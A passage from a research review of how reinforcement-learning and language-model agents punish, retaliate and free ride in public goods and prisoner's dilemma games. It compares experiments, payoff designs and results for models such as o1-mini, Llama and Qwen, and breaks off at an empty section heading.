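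Cooperation survived because defectors still expected to lose more to fines than cooperators did. A cooperator had about a 22 percent chance of meeting an agent that would fine it and so expected to lose 36 points a round, while a defector had about a 79 percent chance and expected to lose 127 points. The difference of 91 points was far larger than the 1 point or so that an agent gave up by contributing. The fines therefore met the condition for deterrence given earlier, even though many were antisocial.

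It is less clear why so few agents penalised cooperation. With 60 cooperators in the group, an agent that penalised cooperation would collect about 150 points a round, compared with about 10 for penalising defection. If many agents switched, however, cooperating would no longer be worthwhile. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in the two-player prisoner's dilemma with penalties, and suggest that agents settled on cooperation there because they explored less as training went on. The large groups may have settled for the same reason, in which case agents that kept exploring could eventually undo the cooperation.

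### Choosing one set of sanctions for everybody

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), each agent learns which role to take but does not decide whether to punish. A table shared by the whole group sets how much an agent in one role takes from, or gives to, a neighbour in another.

In one game, a settlement needs hunters, foragers, cleaners and soldiers. Hunting brings the highest reward but works only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaners and soldiers get no direct reward, although waste and attacks can reduce everyone else's rewards. Agents learning from their own rewards all became foragers, because foraging doesn't depend on anyone else.

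To find a better table, the researchers started with random entries and repeatedly made small changes, keeping a change if it raised the table's score:

score = average group payoff − *λ* × number of rules in the table

Here *λ* sets how strongly the search favours simple tables. For a settlement with waste but no attacks, the search produced one table with two rules. Hunters took 1.45 units from each neighbouring forager and gave 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. Under these rules, groups of agents learned to divide the work and came closer to the best result found by central planning than groups of selfish or altruistic agents did. The search was less reliable in a game about grazing a shared pasture. Only 4 of 30 searches in one version of the game, and 7 of 30 in another, found rules that kept the pasture from running out.

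These results show that a suitable set of sanctions can produce a division of labour among selfish learners, but not that the learners would impose those sanctions themselves. Agents in this model cannot refuse to punish, and the search selects rules for their benefit to the group, not to the agents who enforce them.

### What the payment removes

The designs differ in who identifies violations and what agents need to observe, but all of them either remove the loss of reward that punishing usually brings or don't let agents choose whether to punish.

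| Design | Why agents punish | What decides who is punished | What agents observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Falling behind lowers their reward | Earnings | One another's rewards |
| Köster and colleagues | A bounty of 15 points | The researchers' list of taboo berries | Nearby agents and their marks |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A bonus for punishing as the group does | The group's past punishments | Nearby agents and a public record of punishment |
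| Schmid and colleagues | They keep the fine | The punisher's choice of action to penalise | The share of cooperators in the last round |
| Yaman and colleagues | They have no choice | A table selected for group payoff | Their own payoffs after sanctions |

The bounty in the berry world removes much of the problem that punishment poses among people. An agent that leaves punishing to others saves no fee and gives up 15 points. An agent loses 20 points if it fires at a rule-follower or retaliates against an unmarked punisher. The payoffs therefore discourage second-order free riding, antisocial punishment and feuds from the start. If agents in this world learn not to fire at unmarked agents, that is little evidence of what they would do if punishing rule-breakers and rule-followers lost them the same number of points.

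Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would evolve without it. The reward is a reasonable assumption in a model of human norms, because it can stand for a person's own urge to punish or for the approval of others. It also let the researchers study how agents learn to enforce a rule separately from where the motivation to enforce it comes from.

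Designers could reward real artificial agents for punishing in the same way, but they would need to recognise violations reliably. In the berry world, the program always marks the right agent. Without such a mark, designers may also reward agents for punishing cooperators, as happened in Schmid and colleagues' experiment.

An experiment with people shows how much this condition matters. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player received 20 dollars to keep or split equally with a second player, and a third player could then take money from the first. When the third player received a small bonus for punishing, the punishment rate rose from 51 to 72 percent for people who kept everything and from 8 to 23 percent for people who shared. The gap between the two rates widened slightly, from 43 to 49 percentage points, so the financial incentive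 to share did not weaken. People still shared less, starting before any paid punisher had fined them.

Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers makes their motives unclear, so people no longer trust that sharing will keep them safe. A reinforcement learner that starts with no knowledge of other agents' motives would not react this way. But when the researchers let punishers fine only people who had kept everything, the harm from payment largely disappeared. The berry world has a similar safeguard, because it rewards punishers only for punishing marked agents.

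These designs leave open whether agents would learn to punish if they had to pay the fee themselves and received no reward for it.

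## Whether reinforcement learners show the human failures

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) trained agents under two reward schemes. Punishing a free rider gave an agent a net loss of reward under one scheme and a small net gain under the other. Agents could also punish cooperators, so the experiment tests both whether reinforcement learners will punish when it lowers their own reward and whether they punish the wrong targets.

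### Five agents playing in pairs

Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and each pair stays together for an episode of ten rounds. A simulation lasts 2,000 episodes, and the researchers ran each version 20 times.

In direct punishment, each player decides after every game whether to punish its partner. In third-party punishment, two agents from outside the pair make that decision, each for one of the players. Some populations use both.

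The agents are deep Q-networks. Each has one neural network for playing and another for punishing, and some have a third for choosing partners. A network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, where the state is all the information the network receives. After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

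Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is the next state, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action there. The learning rate *α* sets the size of the correction, and *γ*, which is 0.9 in this experiment, sets the weight of later rewards. Agents usually take the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes they act at random to explore.

Each punishment takes 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target has just defected, the program also gives the punisher a bounty of 7 points under the first scheme or 12 under the second. The punisher therefore has a net loss of 3 points under the first scheme and a net gain of 2 under the second. Punishing an agent that has not just defected loses the punisher 10 points under either scheme.

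| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, first scheme | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Defector, second scheme | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Cooperator, either scheme | −10 | −3 | −13 |

Every agent has a public reputation score. It rises by 1 when the agent cooperates and by 2 when it punishes a defector. It falls by 1 when the agent defects and by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. In some populations, agents use these scores to choose a partner at the start of each episode. No agent can refuse a partner, so popular agents play more games.

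### Punishing at a loss

None of the six kinds of population learned to punish under the first scheme, and cooperation failed in all of them. All six learned to cooperate under the second scheme.

The first scheme relied on reputation to make up for the punisher's loss, since an agent that punished defectors would look better and could attract more partners. But agents chose partners only once every ten rounds, so any benefit came late. Even under the second scheme, agents learned to choose cooperators but did not favour punishers in general. The exception was populations with direct punishment, where they came to favour agents that had punished defectors.

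The agents stopped punishing because it lost them points. This has the same effect on the group as second-order free riding, although the agents were not always leaving the punishment to someone else. When only outsiders could punish, exactly one of them judged each player after a game, so if that agent declined, nobody punished the player.

When agents profit from punishing, they no longer gain by leaving it to others. In one test by Schmid and colleagues, only some of the 16 agents could penalise others, and they kept the fines. Late in training, these agents earned more than the rest, regardless of how many there were.

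Some learners will punish at an immediate loss, even without a bounty, if they can estimate how a fine will change other agents' later behaviour. The agents in *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2008) predict how much more a defector will cooperate after a fine, and they punish if the expected gain exceeds the fee. Groups of more than 250 of these agents sustained cooperation. The method assumes that the other agents are learning too. If an opponent's behaviour seems fixed, the algorithm goes back to choosing the action with the highest immediate reward.

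### Punishing cooperators

Dasgupta and Musolesi call a punishment unjust if the target cooperated in the game just played, whatever the punisher did. A defector that punishes another defector therefore collects the bounty, although that punishment would be antisocial under Herrmann and colleagues' definition. Early in training, many of Schmid and colleagues' agents also defected while penalising others for defecting.

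In populations with direct punishment, antisocial punishment was common for roughly the first 140 episodes. Correct punishment then spread quickly, but defection stayed high until about episode 350. Dasgupta and Musolesi argue that the early antisocial punishment discouraged agents from learning to cooperate, which fits the condition for deterrence given earlier.

These early mistakes can occur without envy or spite. At the start, agents act at random almost nine times in ten, and if both moves and punishments are random, half of all punishments fall on cooperators. Competition for partners led people to fine cooperators in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment, but it does not explain these early mistakes, which occurred whether or not agents chose their partners. Agents in the berry world also punished mistakenly early in training.

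Competition could hardly have encouraged antisocial punishment in this experiment. An agent that punished a cooperator lost 10 points and 3 points of reputation, while the target's reputation fell only if it stopped cooperating as a result. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about what agents would do if they lost little by attacking a rival.

An agent loses 10 in reward each time it punishes and gains 12 only if the target is a defector. If it cannot yet tell defectors from cooperators, it therefore benefits from punishing only when more than five in six of its targets are defectors, so widespread defection made punishing easier to learn. Direct-punishment populations went through a period of widespread defection, and at the end of training they punished only defectors.

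Populations with third-party punishment did better at first but worse by the end. A larger share of their early punishments hit defectors, and they learned to cooperate sooner. But they never stopped punishing cooperators, and the share of punishments that hit cooperators grew as cooperation spread. Part of this growth occurred simply because there were more cooperators to punish. If 95 percent of targets cooperate, an agent that punishes every defector and only one in 19 cooperators still directs half of its punishments at cooperators.

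Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so fast that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. That could explain why an agent fails to punish defectors, but not why it would go on punishing cooperators, since it lost 10 points each time and had plenty of chances to learn from the loss.

Random exploration is another possible cause. The researchers never let the exploration rate for punishing fall below 0.2, and half of those random choices would be punishments, so an agent would punish about one cooperator in ten by accident. But the direct-punishment agents had the same setting, and Dasgupta and Musolesi report that they stopped punishing cooperators altogether. Either the count leaves out random choices or something else caused the difference between the two kinds of population.

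Who does the punishing may not be the only reason the results for direct and third-party punishment differed, because the agents also saw different information when deciding whether to cooperate. The playing network received only the two partners' last moves under direct punishment, but also received their reputations under third-party punishment. The researchers gave each mechanism the inputs that worked best for it.

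### More cooperation, less reward

The populations that cooperated most earned least. The table compares them at the end of training under the second scheme.

| Who punishes | Cooperation | Antisocial punishment | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Lowest | None | Highest |
| Outsiders | Higher | Some | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Some | Lowest |

Agents with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances to punish after each game, and so twice as many chances to make a mistake. Populations with direct punishment did not reach full cooperation, and about a tenth of their agents still defected when they could choose partners, but these populations spent much less on punishing.

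These totals understate the loss from correct punishment. Punishing a defector lowers the group's total by only 1 point because the program adds a bounty of 12 from outside. If the group or its operator had to supply that bounty, punishing a defector would cause a net loss of 13 points, the same as punishing a cooperator. In the berry world, by contrast, the punisher's gain came from what the target lost.

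The experiment also does not show whether punishment made the agents better off. In a version without punishment or partner choice, every agent ended up defecting, but Dasgupta and Musolesi report only the cooperation rate for that version, not the agents' rewards. Their comparison shows which form of punishment wasted the least reward, but it may overstate how well every form performed, because they tuned the agents' learning settings to produce the highest joint reward.

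Populations with direct punishment but no partner choice also went through small cycles after about episode 750. As cooperation rose, agents found fewer defectors and punished less. Some agents then defected again, which made punishing rewarding again. Averages over 20 runs probably understate these swings, because a rise in one population can cancel a fall in another. The cycles can occur without any agent retaliating for a fine, so they are not feuds.

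### Why revenge could not appear

The punishing network's only inputs are the last moves of the two players in the game it is judging. These give four possible states, none of which records who punished whom. An agent therefore cannot treat a partner that has just punished it differently from one that has not.

Some exchanges could still look like revenge. If an agent punishes a partner that has both defected and punished it, the agent may be collecting the bounty for the defection. A researcher who only counted how often one punishment followed another would mistake this for retaliation.

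In separate tests, Dasgupta and Musolesi added reputations to the punishing network's input, and defection took over. But a reputation is a single running total of everything an agent has done to anyone, so agents still cannot tell from reputations who punished them.

Even with a record of past fines, agents would have had to give up a lot of reward to retaliate. Retaliating against a cooperator carries a fee of 10 and takes away 3, and each fine it prevents saves only 3. With rewards multiplied by 0.9 for each round of delay, retaliation would have to prevent a fine in each of the next five rounds before the agent came out ahead.

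### The same limit in other experiments

Other experiments rule out retaliation in different ways. In Schmid and colleagues' larger groups, partners change every round and agents observe only the share of cooperators in the previous round. In their two-player games, the partner stays the same, but agents always observe the same state, so they cannot respond to past actions. Because the fines are transfers between agents, a feud could not lower the group's total reward even if one began.

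*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) has learners play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be fined, so antisocial punishment and revenge against a cooperating punisher are impossible.

In the main version of 't Hoen and colleagues' game, agents form a ring and each can punish the next if it defects, so with three or more agents, none can punish its own punisher. In a version where each agent has more targets, two agents may be able to punish each other, but a punisher fines every defector among its targets and no cooperators, so it cannot single out an agent that fined it. A third version spreads each fine over the whole group, including cooperators and the punisher itself.

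Agents in the berry world can fire back, although the payoffs discourage it. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents share a colour if they last did the same work, which makes it hard to recognise a particular punisher.

Agents that dislike falling behind, like those of Hughes and colleagues, could in principle feud without any memory. Suppose an agent is 1 point behind another and loses *w* points of internal reward for each point it is behind. If it gives up 1 point to fine the other 3, it moves 1 point ahead, which is worthwhile if *w* is greater than 1. The other agent is now 1 point behind and has the same reason to fine back. Two such agents that consider only the next reward could continue until the episode ends or one no longer learns that fining is worthwhile.

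### How an agent could learn to retaliate without anger

In this example with invented payoffs, agents A and B meet every round, and B always defects. If A fines B, B loses 3 points and A gains a net 2 points because of a bounty. B can then give up 1 point to take 3 from A. Each agent remembers what the other did in recent rounds and learns only from its own points.

If B replies with probability *q*, each fine earns A an average of 2 − 3*q* points, which ranges from a gain of 2 when B never replies to a loss of 1 when B always does. A therefore learns to keep fining B if B replies to fewer than two thirds of the fines, and to stop if B replies to more.

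Now suppose A has learned that an agent that replied last time will probably reply again, so A leaves such an agent alone for the next five rounds. Over six rounds, B can expect the following.

| B's behaviour | Lost to A's fines | Fees for replying | B's total loss | A's total from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replies | 18 | 0 | 18 | +12 |
| Replies to every fine | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

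Replying saves B 14 points, so training makes it reply more often. A also does better by holding back, because it would lose a point with every further fine. B ends up defecting almost unpunished, without either agent having felt anything.

The calculation can be made general. If a reply lowers the chance of a fine in the next round by *d*, it pays when

fee for replying < *γ* × *d* × fine

With *γ* at 0.9, a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, the reply must lower that chance by more than 37 percentage points. If the effect lasts for several rounds, a smaller drop is enough.

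### Memory, identity and learning opponents

The illustration stops working if A cannot tell its targets apart. Suppose A meets four defectors equally often and only one of them replies. Punishing then earns A an average of 2 − 3 × ¼ = 1.25 points, so A continues to punish all four. The one that replies loses the fee each time and is still fined as often as before, so it learns to stop replying. A therefore needs to remember which agents have replied. B needs to be able to tell that A has just fined it and to direct its reply at A.

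A must also be able to change its behaviour. If A were a fixed program that punished every defector, B would lose 1 point with each reply and gain nothing. The same condition applies to punishing free riders. In Roberts's simulation from *When Punishment Pays*, defectors can respond to a fine by cooperating, so punishers can influence them during the interaction.

When both agents learn, either may give in first. B loses a point each time it retaliates, and A loses a point each time it punishes an agent that retaliates. If B learns faster from its immediate loss, it stops retaliating before A stops punishing. If A learns faster, it stops punishing first. Whether punishment or retaliation persists therefore depends partly on learning rates and on how much each agent explores, which researchers often choose for other reasons.

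MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated a similar contest between thieves and victims. Their agents used Q-learning to learn from internal rewards, which evolved over generations according to how many points the agents actually earned. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for them to unlearn. They also evolved a reluctance to steal, but it was weak enough that they could quickly learn to rob anyone who did not punish. People in an accompanying experiment behaved in a broadly similar way.

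*Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same group, explains the trade-off. A flexible agent can adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game its opponent can exploit that flexibility. Whether flexibility or rigidity wins depends on how the two sides learn.

This rigidity could help a group if an agent cannot unlearn punishing free riders, because the agent is then hard to intimidate. It could harm the group if an agent cannot unlearn retaliation, because that agent is hard to discipline. Designers determine some of this rigidity when they write the reward. In the illustration, a bounty that left A more than 3 points ahead would keep A punishing even if B retaliated every time.

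*Outlearning extortioners* reviews experiments in which some people also gave in: they at first refused unfair demands but eventually stopped punishing the player who made them. This could happen when they knew that the other player was a preprogrammed computer, or when the other player had an incentive to win. In the researchers' simulations of this contest, a parameter, *ω*, sets how fast the two players adapt relative to each other. When *ω* is close to 0, the player resisting unfair demands hardly changes, so the other has to adapt.

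### An experiment that would test it

A test of retaliation could start from Dasgupta and Musolesi's environment and add a second stage in which agents can reply to a fine. Agents would keep the same labels, and the punishing network would receive a record of who had fined it over the last few rounds. Researchers would pay the bounty only in the first stage and charge the same fee for every reply, whether or not the target had cooperated. Otherwise, the payoffs would discourage retaliation before the agents could learn it.

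The researchers would then compare how often an agent punishes another that has just fined it with how often it punishes one that has not, given the same moves by the players. This excludes behaviour that looks like revenge but comes from two agents collecting bounties. If agents retaliate because retaliation trains others to stop punishing, changing the conditions should have these effects.

| Change to the experiment | Expected effect on retaliation |
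|---|---|
| Hide who imposed each fine | Disappears |
| Give agents new labels every round | Mostly disappears |
| Replace the punishers with fixed programs that ignore replies | Disappears |
| Tell agents which stage is the last | Disappears in that stage |
| Raise the bounty until punishers profit despite replies | Falls |

The agents would need to train under each condition, because an agent moved from one condition to another might keep an old habit for some time. Hiding the punisher should not reduce the number of inputs, since extra information can itself make learning harder, so the researchers could fill the empty inputs with random labels. To measure welfare, they would also need populations without punishment for comparison and would subtract any bounties paid from outside.

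The choice of learner matters too. For the reason Yang and colleagues gave, an ordinary Q-learner can discover the benefit of retaliation only if the punisher responds within the same episode. Otherwise, researchers would need agents that take others' learning into account, such as the foresighted agents.

No published study appears to have run this experiment, but learners have acquired a related form of retaliation. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), each agent's learning rule includes a term for how its behaviour will change the other's next update. These agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma out of self-interest. Schmid and colleagues note that two of them can arrive at tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move and so deters defection by withholding cooperation instead of imposing a fine. If one of two such players defects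 by mistake, they can fall into a feud, though without anger, in which they keep answering each other's defections in turn.

Evolutionary models offer further evidence that payoffs alone can produce retaliation. In Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, retaliation evolves without the assumption that some players retaliate from the start. When mutation keeps introducing new strategies, punishment can still raise cooperation in this model, but it cannot keep everyone cooperating. However, the strategies spread through a population over generations, so the model does not show whether individual agents would learn to retaliate during training.

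## What language-model agents do with the power to punish

The reinforcement learners described so far started with no knowledge of their game, so the payoffs explain most of what they learned. A language model starts with habits from its training and usually keeps them throughout a game. If it fines a free rider in the first round, it cannot have learned to do so from that game's payoffs.

Experiments that only prompt a model measure tendencies it already has. They don't show what it would do after thousands of training rounds with fines, when it might learn to stop punishing to avoid the fee for doing so, or to retaliate because retaliating increases its reward.

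### Habits from earlier training

Language models will punish even without an obvious reward. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated agents saw another player act selfishly and could pay to punish that player. 64.8 percent punished when others could see the decision, and 48.9 percent still did when it was private, although punishing could no longer improve their reputation.

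Emotional language may influence these decisions. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and language models played 60 rounds as onlookers. They saw how another player had divided some money, then could pay between 0 and 9 points to wipe out that player's earnings. The models also reported their emotions. The study concludes that emotion mattered more than cost in the models' decisions. The reported emotions are text from the same model, so they are not evidence of anger. But if the models have learned to connect outrage with punishment, they may reproduce some human failures without feeling anything.

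Training models to follow instructions also changes how they play, but not always in the same direction. *Coopshift* (2026) compares seven families of models before and after such training. On average, the trained models cooperated less than the originals in 66 of 68 versions of its two-choice games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that instruction training raised first-round contributions to a public good. A result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

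### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a group with punishment and a group without it. The design comes from a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The program multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and shared it among its members. Each agent then received another 20 tokens, and those in the sanctioning group could spend 1 token to give another member 1 or take 3 away. Without fines, every agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if none contributed.

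The prompts gave agents no goal. They showed each agent its own last five rounds and an anonymous record of the others, with new labels every round. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Fines per reward | Free riders | Earnings per round | Lost to fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
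| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
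| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, and a reward moves 1 token from one agent to another without changing the total. Without fines, average earnings would therefore be 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution, and any shortfall must come from fees and fines.

People in the original experiment imposed 1.66 fines for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it fined. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that the models understand deterrence. Agents seem just as reluctant to punish when they write the rules, since they never proposed costly punishment by peers in 30 discussions in *Internal vs. External* (2026).

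But a low ratio can also mean that agents gave many rewards. Llama's earnings imply that its agents each spent about 1.1 tokens a round on fines, slightly more than the 0.96 that students in Melbourne spent in their first 15 rounds.

Two models earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if they had neither contributed nor fined. In the single run of o3-mini with high reasoning, contributions should have added 7.5 tokens per agent per round, but fees and fines removed about 10.6. This matches the human pattern of high contributions and low welfare, but there was no version without sanctions, so we can't tell what the agents would have earned without them.

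The totals count all fines together, so they don't show which fines were antisocial. Agents could not take revenge on a particular punisher, because the labels changed every round. Even so, the four models without extended reasoning often mentioned the risk when explaining their fines and rewards. GPT-4o sorted these explanations by motive and found a wish to avoid punishment or retaliation in 31 percent of them. Since targeted revenge was impossible, this may be a habit from human writing more than a calculation about the game.

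### Why the reasoning models free rode

The lower five rows of the table list reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All the free riders were among these five. o1-mini contributed least, and its explanations often repeat the textbook argument against contributing.

| Reason given for a contribution decision | Models without extended reasoning | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
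| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Benefiting from others' contributions | 0.1% | 28.3% |

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. This is correct for a single round if the other members' contributions are held fixed. But over 15 rounds, seven agents that all reasoned this way earned 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 46.8 for Llama's agents. o1-mini also tended to avoid the group where others could have punished it, often citing risk or complexity.

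Not all the reasoning models were free riders. With low or medium reasoning, o3-mini mostly contributed about half its tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning switched between cooperating and defecting, but each had only one run. Teo cites Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) as further evidence that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games.

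The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their developers and training. The models' written explanations may not reflect what produced their decisions. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

### Generosity that looks like deterrence

Llama's agents contributed almost everything and nearly always chose the sanctioning group, but sanctions may not be why they contributed so much. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the fine from 3 tokens to 1, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens. It contributed 18.5 when they raised the fee from 1 to 3. These were single runs, but they suggest that the model would have contributed generously under almost any rules.

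Newer models can be equally insensitive to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a game without punishment. Six players started with 40 units each and had ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fell short, they lost all the units they had kept with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

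Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributing could only lose them money. Several could correctly identify the strategy with the higher expected payoff, yet their contributions hardly changed. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

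*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour across 30 classic social experiments. The best score was 0.85 when models predicted the direction of an effect, but only 0.45 when they had to reproduce the effect by playing the participants. A model may therefore be able to explain why fines deter free riding and still not respond to them.

### Fines aimed at high contributors

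Teo compared games with and without fines, using Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count roughly measures its size). Teo copied the game that Herrmann and colleagues used in 16 cities.

In the table, the targeting slope is the extra punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means high contributors received more punishment. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next.

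| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Punished, then punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
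| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Fines did not raise language-model agents' final contributions at any model size, and contributions were up to 2.3 tokens lower with fines than without. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, fines raised final contributions by about 12 tokens.

Poor targeting does not fully explain this. If the slope is in punishment points, each extra token that a 32-billion-parameter agent contributed reduced its punishment by 0.25 points, saving it 0.75 tokens in fines. Contributing that token cost it only 0.6 tokens, so the fines gave these agents a small reason to contribute more, but they contributed slightly less.

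Teo's prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The prompt that asks for a contribution describes the pot, past contributions and the agent's earnings, but not fines. Agents therefore could not respond to the threat of fines, which had an immediate effect on the students in Zurich. At most, the agents could notice that they had earned less than expected. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the rules that agents read before contributing include the punishment stage. Teo's result shows that unannounced fines did not help these models, but not how they would respond to a threat they knew about.

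The near-zero correlations in the last column have a similar explanation. When an agent chooses whom to fine, its prompt shows only the current round's contributions, with no record of past fines. Even a model inclined to take revenge would therefore have shown almost no retaliation.

The prompts can be used to test whom the models fine, because the agent mainly sees contributions. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters targeted high contributors from the first round, before any fine could have been retaliation. Teo describes this as a reflex against the most conspicuous contributor. The 7-billion-parameter model does not fit that description, since it targeted low contributors in round one and high contributors over the whole game.

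Small models may also give members larger fines just because larger numbers appear beside their names. Researchers could check this by listing the tokens each member kept instead of the tokens each contributed. If the models are matching numbers, their fines should shift towards free riders.

The slope also does not quite measure antisocial punishment as Herrmann and colleagues define it, because it leaves out what the punisher contributed. A generous agent that fined another generous agent would raise the slope too.

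Teo also varied the name of the sanction, which was "deduction" in the main results and "fee", "points" or "punishment" in other versions. No name consistently led to higher contributions. This is a weak test of wording because the contribution prompt did not include the name.

Teo treats the targeting results as secondary and in need of replication, because the slope changed direction with model size and varied substantially with wording. The program also recorded a fine of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. All six models belong to one older family and are small by current standards. Only the largest clearly targeted low contributors. Larger models might choose better targets, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

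### Retaliation and forgiveness

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested a much more capable model, Google's Gemini Pro, in a game where an agent can see that its opponent has betrayed it. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the profit on every unit. In the version they tested,

profit = own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

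If each firm responds to the other in its own interest, each produces 5 units and earns 25. Each would earn 28.1 if both produced 3.75. The Gemini agents started at 5 and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round without talking to each other.

In round 6, the researchers took control of one firm and raised its output to 5.625. The Gemini agent raised its own output to 5. When the researchers cut that firm's output to 2.5 in round 7, the agent went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues interpret this as retaliation followed by forgiveness.

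However, the retaliation cost the agent almost nothing. Against an opponent producing 5.625, the agent's most profitable output was about 4.7. Producing 5 instead reduced its own profit by only 0.1 and the opponent's by 1.8. It also earned the agent 0.8 more than staying at 3.75 would have. The agent was mostly withdrawing cooperation that was no longer profitable, whereas a player in a public goods game has to give up tokens to impose a fine.

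The agent gave up more when it forgave. Against an opponent producing 2.5, it earned 32.8 by producing 3.75, when it could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25. Returning to cooperation could still increase its total earnings over the remaining rounds.

The agent's behaviour at the end of the game also suggests strategy. In the final round, it chose the output that maximised its own profit. Yao and colleagues report that agents stopped punishing in the last round because punishment had no future use. An agent that retaliated purely out of habit would have no reason to treat the last round differently.

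The instructions may have encouraged retaliation. In the paper's other game, where agents bid for a shared resource, one prompt instructed them to punish an exploitative opponent by bidding high in the next round. If the agents in the production game received similar advice, they were partly following instructions when they retaliated.

### Why the results differ

Gemini's retaliation does not contradict the near-zero correlations among the Qwen agents, because the experiments gave agents different information and different ways to respond.

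| Experiment | What an agent knows about who harmed it | Cost of hitting back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Nothing, and its prompt omits past fines | 1 token per 3 taken | Almost no link between being punished and punishing |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | How much punishment it received, but not from whom | 1 token per 3 taken | Agents could not target a known punisher |
| Yao and colleagues | It has only one opponent and sees what that opponent produced | Almost nothing | Retaliation, then a return to cooperation |

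Gemini Pro is also far more capable than any of the Qwen models, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the model, its memory or the cost of retaliation made the difference. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses a design that could isolate the effect of memory. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, some agents see only the current outcome, while others also see the previous round's outcome and whether anyone apologised. Researchers could do the same with fines by using one model for all the agents and giving only some of them a record of who fined them.

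### A model trained on shared rewards

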